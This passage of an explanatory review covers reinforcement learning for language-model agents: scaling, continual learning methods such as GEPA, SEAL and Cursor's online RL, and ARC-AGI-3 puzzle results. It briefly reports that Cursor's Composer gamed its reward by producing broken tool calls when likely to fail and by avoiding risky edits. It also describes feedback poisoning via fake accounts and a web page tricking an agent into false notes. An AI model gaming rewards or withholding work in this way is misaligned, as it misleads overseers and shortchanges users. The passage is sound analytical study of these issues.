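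Long tasks also take time that extra machines can't save. Suppose one attempt lasts a day and training needs 300 updates. If every update has to use attempts by the latest version of the model, the run takes 300 days. Developers can shorten the run by letting updates continue while attempts are still running, but then the model learns from attempts that an older version began. In RAGEN, agents learned faster and generalized better from fresh attempts. In the mathematics study just mentioned, the best setting let training run up to eight updates ahead of the attempts. At that limit, the 300 updates would still take more than five weeks.

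Much professional work also lacks a clear test. Patel raised the case of a woman who starts a business and learns after ten years whether it has succeeded. GRPO would need her to start the same business in the same market eight times. Luck would be another problem. On Frozen Lake, the benefit of filtering tasks disappeared once 80% or more of the environment's behavior was random, because differences in reward were then a poor measure of skill. The result of a management decision may be just as noisy, and a manager can't repeat the decision thousands of times.

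Only some research can be scored quickly. A program can check a formal proof or measure whether a new method trains a network faster, but the value of a research question may take years to become clear. Developers can break research into parts they can score, with some risk of training the model for the wrong thing. *Bits per sample* notes that models which excel at coding competitions still leave obvious bugs and hard-to-maintain code in real projects. A quick fix that passes the tests gets the same reward as a well-designed one, and the model is likely to find the quick fix first.

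*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes the industry's current approach as either collecting human data for every economically valuable task or giving models enough examples of people exploring that they learn to explore on their own. Collecting data for every task is expensive but predictable. Teaching models to explore would help more with long tasks that lack clear tests, but it is still unproven.

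### Returns on more computation

If RL is inefficient, developers can try to make up for it with more computing power. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what this buys. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips used in AI training. This is the mathematics study cited above. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of computation C grows:

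R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a model reaches 75% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid.

The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. The combined recipe, ScaleRL, had an estimated ceiling of 61% on problems held back from training, higher than the published recipes it was compared with. Some technical details raised the ceiling considerably. For example, the machines that generate attempts and the machines that update the weights calculate slightly different probabilities. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised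 the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, including how the program normalizes advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

A larger starting model helped most. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, a much larger model matched and then overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computation. This fits the view that RL works best when the model has already learned a great deal in pretraining.

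The ceiling is hard to observe because, as *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports, the S-curve usually flattens only with more computation than most training runs use. Before then, a simpler rule fits about as well, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. In mathematics, both rules predicted results reliably up to about twice the computation used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also worked with single answers to mathematics and coding problems, without tools. Moonshot's K3 report shows agent scores rising with RL computation, but nobody seems to have published a study of agents on long tasks as thorough as ScaleRL.

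Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's published charts. Giving the o1 model 100 times as much computation when it answers raises its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL training, the score rises only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Matching the first improvement would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL training.

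Ord attributes the progress so far to RL having started out very cheap. His longer post, *How well does RL scale*, illustrates this with the cost of successive models. If RL starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, the first tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, the second raises it to 2 times, and the third to 11 times. In October 2025 he thought the leading companies were close to spending as much on RL as on pretraining, and that most later gains would have to come from letting models work longer on each task.

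One reader replied that RL also raises the highest level a model can reach, however long it works. Ord agreed but said that users then have to pay for the longer attempts. Another reader noted that a constant inefficiency would shift the curve without flattening it, so the lack of information per attempt doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. Increasing task length could explain it, because each new bit of information then takes more compute to learn than the last.

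Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) objects to the evidence because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and Ord had only a few data points. On comparable tests, the ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as fast with added computation as GRPO did, so the rate of improvement depends on the training method. Better environments have probably raised it too. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks need longer attempts, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The factor of 10,000 is therefore best read as a rough description of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

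### Longer tasks in practice

Agents can now do much longer tasks than in 2023. The research group METR measures this with a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. A correction in March lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

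These figures show that training hasn't stalled at the task lengths Ord was discussing in 2025. By the opening arithmetic, if failures come at a constant rate during a task, the horizon is inversely proportional to that rate. Going from 214 minutes to 12 hours then requires cutting the failure rate by a factor of about 3.4, which is much less daunting than tripling the task length sounds.

The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from RL, because developers also changed the pretrained models, the mid-training, the scaffolds and the amount of computation used per attempt. Separating these effects would require training copies of one model with different amounts of RL and measuring each copy's horizon in the same scaffold. METR's tasks are also mostly technical work with a result that can be scored, the kind of work RL suits best.

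## Can agents keep learning after deployment?

METR's tests start every task afresh. An agent may complete a job that would take a skilled person twelve hours, but it carries nothing it learned into the next one. Learning after deployment is a separate ability. It would let an agent that struggled with a three-knock chest on Monday open such chests faster by Friday.

There are three places to store the lesson about knocking. The agent can write a note, which the scaffold adds to the context when another chest turns up. An optimizer, a program that runs outside the agent, can rewrite the agent's standing instructions or its library of skills (Voyager's stored program code is one such library). Or a training program can change the weights, so that the agent is more likely to knock without a reminder.

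| | Notes and memory | Rewritten prompts or skills | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | Text about past attempts | Instructions or code for all later attempts | New values for the network's weights |
| Main cost | The model rereads the notes at each use | Trial attempts to test each revision | Training hardware and many scored attempts |
| Typical failure | A wrong note, or a good one that the agent never finds | Rules that fit only the practice tasks | Damage to older abilities |
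| Is it reinforcement learning (RL)? | Only if the notes count as part of the policy | Trial and error, but without training the network | Yes, if rewards drive the update |

*Reflexion*, an early system that learned from notes, defines the policy as the model's weights together with the agent's memory, so every new note counts as a change to the policy. But the method doesn't guarantee that the change is an improvement. A note helps only if the model draws the right lesson from a failure and later acts on it, whereas a policy gradient directly raises the probability of actions that earned reward.

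### Reflexion and GEPA

*Reflexion* (2023) describes "verbal" reinforcement, in which a language model turns the score from each attempt into a written summary of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds that summary to the context for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on the household game ALFWorld by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. It also added 20% on a question-answering test and up to 11% on programming problems. These gains came from retrying tasks the agent had already failed, so they don't show that it would do better on new ones.

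The lessons have to become general instructions to help with new tasks. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It picks one, runs the agent with it on a few practice tasks, and gives a language model the full record, including the score and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. The language model diagnoses the problem and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, the optimizer tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

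GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that hold the top score on at least one validation task, and it is more likely to choose a prompt that leads on more tasks. On four tasks, this raised the average score by about 12 points, compared with 6 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

One of the agents answered questions by searching twice. Its original instruction for the second search only named the inputs and the output. The evolved instruction filled most of a page. Under it, for example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the agent was to search for the region next.

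Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Before | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
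| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks with about a sixth of the attempts. The paper's larger figure, "up to 35x fewer", comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GRPO was a weak baseline on that task because it had left the model slightly worse than before training.

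Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's efficiency to the richness of language. An error message may show which line is faulty, unlike a pass-or-fail reward. GEPA spent most of its attempts checking candidate prompts. Excluding those checks, it needed between 6 and 179 attempts on each of four tasks to match GRPO's best validation score.

This is good evidence that rewriting a prompt can beat a particular RL run, but weaker evidence that prompts can replace RL. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA from 24,000 attempts, which suggests that it was a poor fit for the task or that the run wasn't strong. Agrawal is also a lead author of *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which states that changing the context typically can't match the gains from updating the weights. In a comparison by Chang and Chen, cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026),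 GRPO's advantage depended on the task. This result suggests that a short instruction may be enough for some tasks, while others may need changes that a search over prompts doesn't easily find.

### Do the rewritten prompts last?

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran GEPA on the same six tasks and again found large gains, from 51.1% to 62.5% on average for Qwen3 8B. Chen then tried a much simpler method that shows a language model a few random examples, asks it for a prompt, tests that prompt and keeps the best one so far, without diagnosing failures. On GPT-4.1 mini, the simple method tied with GEPA on average, though only in a single run, and used 55% fewer attempts. It did better on following instructions, while GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math.

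Chen compared prompt methods only with one another, so the audit does not test whether GEPA outperforms GRPO. It also shows how much such scores depend on the setup. Chen's unmodified Qwen model scored 47% on AIME-2025, while the GRPO-trained model in the original paper scored 38%.

All these experiments optimize a prompt once for a fixed kind of task, but a deployed agent keeps encountering new kinds. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested repeated optimization as new tasks were added, using an agent based on GPT-5.5 and difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each optimizer first worked on one set of tasks. The researchers then added new tasks, tested the agent on the enlarged set and ran the optimizer again.

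| Optimizer | First set, after optimizing | Enlarged set, before more optimizing | Enlarged set, after more optimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly by adding lessons about individual tasks. It also seemed to contain details copied from those tasks, which may not help on new ones. Meta Harness edits the scaffold's code instead. Its changes carried over well at first, but a second round made results worse. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

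The experiment is a suitable test of learning in use, but it is small. The percentages are consistent with 12 tasks at first and 22 later, with two attempts at each. If those counts are right, GEPA succeeded on only one fewer attempt than the unmodified agent. The researchers also work for RELAI, whose method performed best. *MAGE* (2026) provides some independent support for the finding about overfitting. There, GEPA had only 30 training examples, and a cluster of similar failures pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

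### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

A note takes up space in the context every time the agent reads it, which is one reason to move a lesson into the weights. Doing so takes more than training on the relevant text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about short factual passages, without the passages in its context. The model answered 32.7% correctly before training on the passages and 33.5% afterward.

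SEAL has the model write a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from a passage. Training on the passage and the list together raised the model's test score to 39.7%. RL then improved the lists. For each passage, the model wrote five lists, a program trained a separate copy of the model on each, and the model learned to write more like the list whose copy scored highest. After two rounds, its lists raised the score to 47.0%, slightly more than lists by GPT-4.1 (46.3%).

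The model stores a fact through ordinary training on text, and RL teaches it to prepare that text. The team also tried GRPO and PPO for the RL step, but training was unstable.

SEAL also did well on visual puzzles, where each self-edit specified training settings and ways to vary the examples. RL raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. But the team tested SEAL on only eight puzzles, and chose ones that the model could solve with good settings.

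SEAL is impractical for deployed agents for three reasons. It is slow, because scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five edits each would take two to three hours if run one edit at a time. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which a deployed agent rarely has. And when Zweiger and colleagues applied edits one after another, the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier passages. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, even one that rebuilds the scaffold, but both that work and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

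### Cursor retrains on its users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of models that people are using. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

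0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Policy gradients need attempts from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each update to users and collects their reactions before making the next. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the benefit came from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

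Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs tests before release. In a controlled comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they come from real users, who are much harder to simulate than a computer.

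Training on live feedback also caused problems that a frozen model would have avoided. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by producing a broken call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

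Composer learns by RL after release. In his interview with Sequoia, Javed counts both Cursor models as continual learning but considers the method inefficient because each update pools data from a huge number of people. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. If one user in 100,000 owns a chest that needs three knocks, that user's feedback makes up about 0.001% of an average update, so the shared model may improve at programming in general without getting better at opening that chest.

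The large laboratories have disclosed less about this kind of learning. Anthropic's "Dreaming" feature, from 2026, consolidates information from an agent's past sessions, and Wang and colleagues list it among memory systems. No large laboratory seems to have described a general agent whose weights change separately for each user.

### Forgetting old tasks and failing to learn new ones

Pooling also has a technical purpose. According to Javed, updating a whole network on one example at a time badly damages what it has already learned, and Cursor avoids this by using large batches from many users. Researchers call the damage catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes.

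Suppose two weights determine how strongly an agent favors knocking on a chest. One applies to all chests and the other only to oak ones, so the score for knocking on an oak chest is their sum. Training has to raise that sum from 0 to 1. If both weights have the same step size, each rises by 0.5, which also raises the score for knocking on an iron chest to 0.5, although the agent learned nothing about iron chests. If the oak weight's step size is 99 times as large, the oak weight rises by 0.99 and the general weight by only 0.01, so the score for iron chests barely changes.

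Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable" if every weight has its own step size and the network learns those step sizes from experience. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that matter for it.

He combines this with a remedy for another problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time becomes unable to learn new tasks. Sutton thinks this happens because training gradually reduces the variety in the network's initial random weights. Continual backpropagation restores some of that variety by adding units with new random weights during ordinary training. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2024. On long series of image-recognition and RL problems, standard networks declined until they learned no better than a shallow network, while networks trained with continual backpropagation kept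 their ability to learn.

That result concerns plasticity, so it doesn't show that forgetting can be solved. It also came from networks far smaller than modern language models, for which the combined solution is still a research plan.

Language models do lose plasticity in at least some conditions. Tiwari and colleagues used RL to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and then on a fact-checking task. Its accuracy on fact-checking fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run, while a model without the mathematics training learned the task. A model trained first on physics could also still learn it, and reached 19.9% accuracy.

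In their remedy, fast-slow training, GEPA revises a set of prompts, RL trains the model's weights for six steps with those prompts in its context, and the cycle repeats. The prompts hold details of the task, so the weights need to change less. At the same score, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70% lower. After training on mathematics, the model learned fact-checking almost as well as a fresh model, and after training on physics it reached 24.2%.

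The researchers also ran both methods through three tasks in a row, switching every 200 steps. On the second task, predicting the output of computer code, RL alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combination reached 39.8%. The combination also had a higher estimated ceiling on single tasks, such as fact-checking, where it was 25.0% against 17.3% for RL alone.

These are the most encouraging results at language-model scale, but they still come from laboratory training on a few large tasks with reliable scores. Closeness to the original model is only an indirect measure of forgetting. To justify using it, Tiwari and colleagues rely partly on earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that models tend to forget more the further they move from their starting point.

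### Privacy, poisoned feedback and outdated tests

Even with a perfect learning algorithm, a shared product that keeps learning could leak one customer's data to another. RL reinforces text that the model wrote, which may include a customer's code or a password that the agent copied from a file. After enough reinforcement, the model could reproduce that text in another customer's session. An operator can delete a note that contains a password, but removing the password's effect from the weights may mean returning to an earlier version and training again without it.

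Separate weights for each customer would reduce this risk. SEAL stores its updates in small add-on matrices, a technique known as LoRA, so many versions could share one full copy of the model. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. But a small customer produces little feedback, and each separate version would lose the large batches that keep Cursor's updates stable.

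Feedback from the public can also be malicious. Take the simplified Tab reward and a harmful suggestion that honest users accept 10% of the time. The model would normally learn not to show it, because 10% is below the 25% threshold. If a fraction f of the responses comes from fake accounts that always accept, the acceptance rate becomes

f + 0.1(1 − f)

which passes 25% once f exceeds one in six. For a popular programming language, an attacker would need an enormous number of accounts. For an obscure library that a dozen people use, three of the twelve would do. Notes are open to attack as well, since a malicious web page can trick an agent into recording something false, but a person can read the note and find the error.

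Frequent updates also make safety test results go out of date quickly. With a new version every five hours, a two-week test by outside experts would be about 67 versions behind by the time it finished. Automatic tests can keep up, but comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a slow decline. If each version scored 0.1 points lower on a safety test, no single drop would look alarming, but the score would fall by about 14 points in a month. Developers can catch this by comparing every version with a fixed reference, provided they already have a test for the behavior that is changing.

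### Are long contexts and regular retraining enough?

Sonya Huang of Sequoia described to Sutton and Javed a possible division of labor in which skills that everyone needs go into the shared weights and personal details go into the context. Developers could then retrain the shared model every few months, or every few hours as Cursor does, and no customer would need a model that learns separately.

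Storing what an agent learns as written notes has several advantages. Much of what a new employee learns, such as a client's preferences or the steps for releasing software, can be written down. A note can be written after one example and works immediately. It stays private to the customer and doesn't disturb the model's other abilities. The same notes become more useful as base models improve. Prompts can also help a model they weren't written for, whereas weight updates can't simply be moved between models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points.

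Sutton replies that building a language model involves forming and organizing new concepts in its weights, and that this shouldn't happen only once. A context also holds only records of experience, and some skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, are hard to put into a record.

Context length also limits how much an agent can retain. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens a day fills a million-token context in five days. After that it has to summarize or search its records, and it may discard a detail before it's clear that the detail matters. Retraining doesn't solve this for knowledge that only one customer has, because developers have little reason to train a shared model on it.

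The two answers apply to different kinds of lesson. For the three-knock chest, a one-line note is better than any weight update. An agent may also need a feel for a large, badly documented code repository, and nobody knows yet how much of that notes can capture. A direct test would give two copies of an agent the same months of work, let one keep notes and the other update its weights, and then give both unfamiliar problems from the same workplace. The closest existing evidence comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who found that combining prompts and weight updates worked better than either alone. So, at least for a small model on automatically scored tasks, weight updates could still teach the model something that GEPA's prompts did not supply.

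## Are language models replacing reinforcement-learning agents in games and robotics?

Reinforcement learning (RL) had its clearest successes in games and robot control. For one design to win across domains, pretrained models would have to beat specialized RL agents there too. Few fair comparisons exist, and the best-documented one uses a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence.

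### Puzzle games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. In later levels, they have to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable objects, so players can't rely on outside knowledge, such as that keys open chests. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

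The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level it completes,

score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

up to a cap, with later levels counting for more. The human figure comes from a better-than-typical tester on a first try. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as that person earns 1% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes.

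This is a hard test for classic RL agents, which usually need a great deal of practice. Even so, an RL agent called StochasticGoose, built by Dries Smit at Tufa Labs, won a preview contest in the summer of 2025. It scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It used a small image-processing network that learned as it played. According to Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the network predicts whether an action will change the picture, and the agent favors actions that probably will. StochasticGoose was therefore an RL agent only in a loose sense, since it learned which moves had an effect and then searched among them more or less at random until it won.

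StochasticGoose completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions, or about 14,200 per level. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives a limit of 96,000 steps for each of the three hidden games, so StochasticGoose came close to the maximum of 288,000. The best entry with a language model, Fluxonian, scored 8.04%. It completed only five levels but used about 2,400 actions per level. Those levels may have been easier, so the sixfold difference doesn't prove that Fluxonian learned faster.

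ARC Prize acknowledged that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search. For the full benchmark, it set out to reject levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Official runs also stop when an agent has used five times as many actions as a person takes on a level. In one preview game, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 moves before it learned what it could click on. The notes to podcaster Tim Scarfe's interview with the Tufa team describe StochasticGoose's method as brute force that collapsed once the scoring took efficiency into account.

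### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC Prize released the full benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This isn't directly comparable to the 12.58% that StochasticGoose, a tiny RL agent, scored on the preview. The preview had three hidden games, many of them easier to brute-force, and its scoring compared action counts without squaring the ratio. An agent that took ten times as many actions as a person would therefore get 10% for a level instead of 1%.

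The language models then improved very quickly. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, quotes a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, also from July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of minimal scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

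Astra scored 62.7%, which probably means it played better than most of the people the designers recruited. A score of 100% corresponds to a good tester rather than an average one. OpenAI estimates from game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, and Astra's score comes from a separate hidden set that the designers made harder.

Competitors with far less computing power have also moved to language models. ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, where entries can't call a frontier model because they have no network access. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize of 2026 with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open language model that plays by writing Python code. ARC Prize calls this entry a spiritual successor to StochasticGoose. The team found that the model played better when it improvised than when it used hand-crafted tools. Second place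 went to a model that takes pictures of the board as input and chooses one action at a time. Scores under these limits are much lower than Astra's. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported an official result of 16.53 on the contest's hidden games, with a nine-hour limit.

These results show pretrained models overtaking a small agent that learned during play, but they don't show that RL has become unnecessary. Developers now use RL to train their language models, and a developer could also train one on thousands of similar puzzle games. The benchmark's designers suspect that something like this happened with earlier versions. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-color code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's skill came from general pretraining and how much from rewards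 in game-like environments.

### What the harness gap means

Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from a different harness around the same model. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

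| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with the most reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model that reasons in private loses those thoughts after each move, while a model without private reasoning has to put more of its thinking into the notes it keeps between moves.

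OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so about 42 pictures alone would fill that space, and a model could have lost its first observations partway through a long game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

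A language agent's weights stay fixed during a game, so discarding its context has much the same effect as resetting an RL agent's weights every few moves. StochasticGoose kept what its network had learned as it played, so the adapter is arguably the fairer condition for comparing the two kinds of agent. Comparisons between language models should use the same harness. Headlines comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed results from two harnesses. With the same harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

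A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. With one built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but the vendor's own figure doesn't show how the setup would do in a contest run by ARC Prize. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. That description fits a hand-built harness better than the Provider Adapter, which mainly adds general memory methods.

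With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. In its notes, Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, then planned with them, which may explain how it learned so quickly. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote search programs for individual games, including one that predicted how moving guards would patrol a maze. *Schema* (2026) describes agents designed around this idea, which infer the rules of an unknown game as a program.

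ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent handles a game it has never seen. The best RL agents were strongest after enormous amounts of practice at one game, so Astra's success doesn't imply it could beat AlphaZero at Go. The games also don't change while the player thinks, and ARC Prize notes that their rules involve no chance.

### A grid world with a hidden reward

An older and much simpler experiment, in *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of uncertainty. Agents could move up, down, left or right on a small square grid. In the first version, the reward was always in the top-right corner, and the agents received its coordinates. In the second, the reward was in a new random place each time, and the agents had to search for it.

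The GPT and Gemini models solved the first version immediately. An RL agent needed several hundred moves of practice, because it had no way to tell that one pair of numbers in its input was a destination. In the second version, no language model could reliably search the whole grid. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 came closest, covering most of it. The limit was twice as many moves as there were cells, and a back-and-forth sweep would have reached every cell in less than half that many. The models also had a list of every place they had visited, but they didn't use it systematically.

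The researchers also used GPT-4 as a world model. An RL agent practiced in a grid simulated by GPT-4 and then moved to the real one. In the first version, the agent learned the best route without any real practice. In the second, it needed up to a million simulated steps, but then learned to search the whole real grid with far less real practice than an agent starting from scratch. GPT-4 was bad at choosing random places for the reward and picked some much more often than others, but the places varied enough for the agent to learn to look everywhere.

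So a language model that played unreliably was still useful as a practice environment for an RL agent. The practical benefit is less clear. The five-by-five grid used to test the simulators has only 100 combinations of position and move, and the prompt spelled out the rules, so a programmer could have written the simulator in a few lines. The method would matter more where the rules are hard to write down, but GPT-4's predictions would also be harder to trust there.

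The weak search results come from models that are several generations old. Astra had to explore to find the goals of its puzzles, so it would be surprising if it failed on a small grid. ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence of how agents handle environments where the same action can have different results, because its puzzles have no such randomness. The grid experiment didn't test this either, since only the location of the reward was random.

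### Language models inside game-playing agents

Some systems combine the two traditions more closely. AlphaProof, the DeepMind program discussed in Silver and Sutton's manifesto, puts a language model inside an AlphaZero-style search. It treats a proof as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and a move is the next line in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The model suggests lines and estimates how close each position is to a finished proof. The search explores the most promising lines, and successful proofs become training data for the model.

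AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a separate geometry program it reached silver-medal standard. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary prose, without formal search. These more general models did better than the hybrid AlphaProof, though they had also been trained with RL. AlphaProof still has the advantage that a computer can verify every step of its proofs, whereas people had to grade the prose proofs.

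SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is an agent built on the language model Gemini that plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing. In an unfamiliar game, it can improve without more human examples, because a Gemini model sets it tasks and estimates how well it did, and the next version trains on the results. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor. Its self-improvement is close to the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton want, except that the reward is a model's estimate and the agent started from human data.

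Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2025, is an RL agent that does not use a language model. Its world model learned from videos of people playing Minecraft, paired with their key presses and mouse movements. The agent then practiced by RL entirely inside that world model. It became the first agent to obtain a diamond in Minecraft without practicing in the real game. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. It still did better than an agent that the team built by training a pretrained vision-language model to imitate the same recordings, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because only Dreamer 4 practiced.

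### Robots that improve through their own attempts

In robotics, the closest equivalent of a language agent is a vision-language-action model. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, until it can turn camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" directly into movements. Unlike SayCan, it has no fixed list of skills and no separate planner. Most of this training is imitation, so the model can replace an RL-trained controller without learning from any reward.

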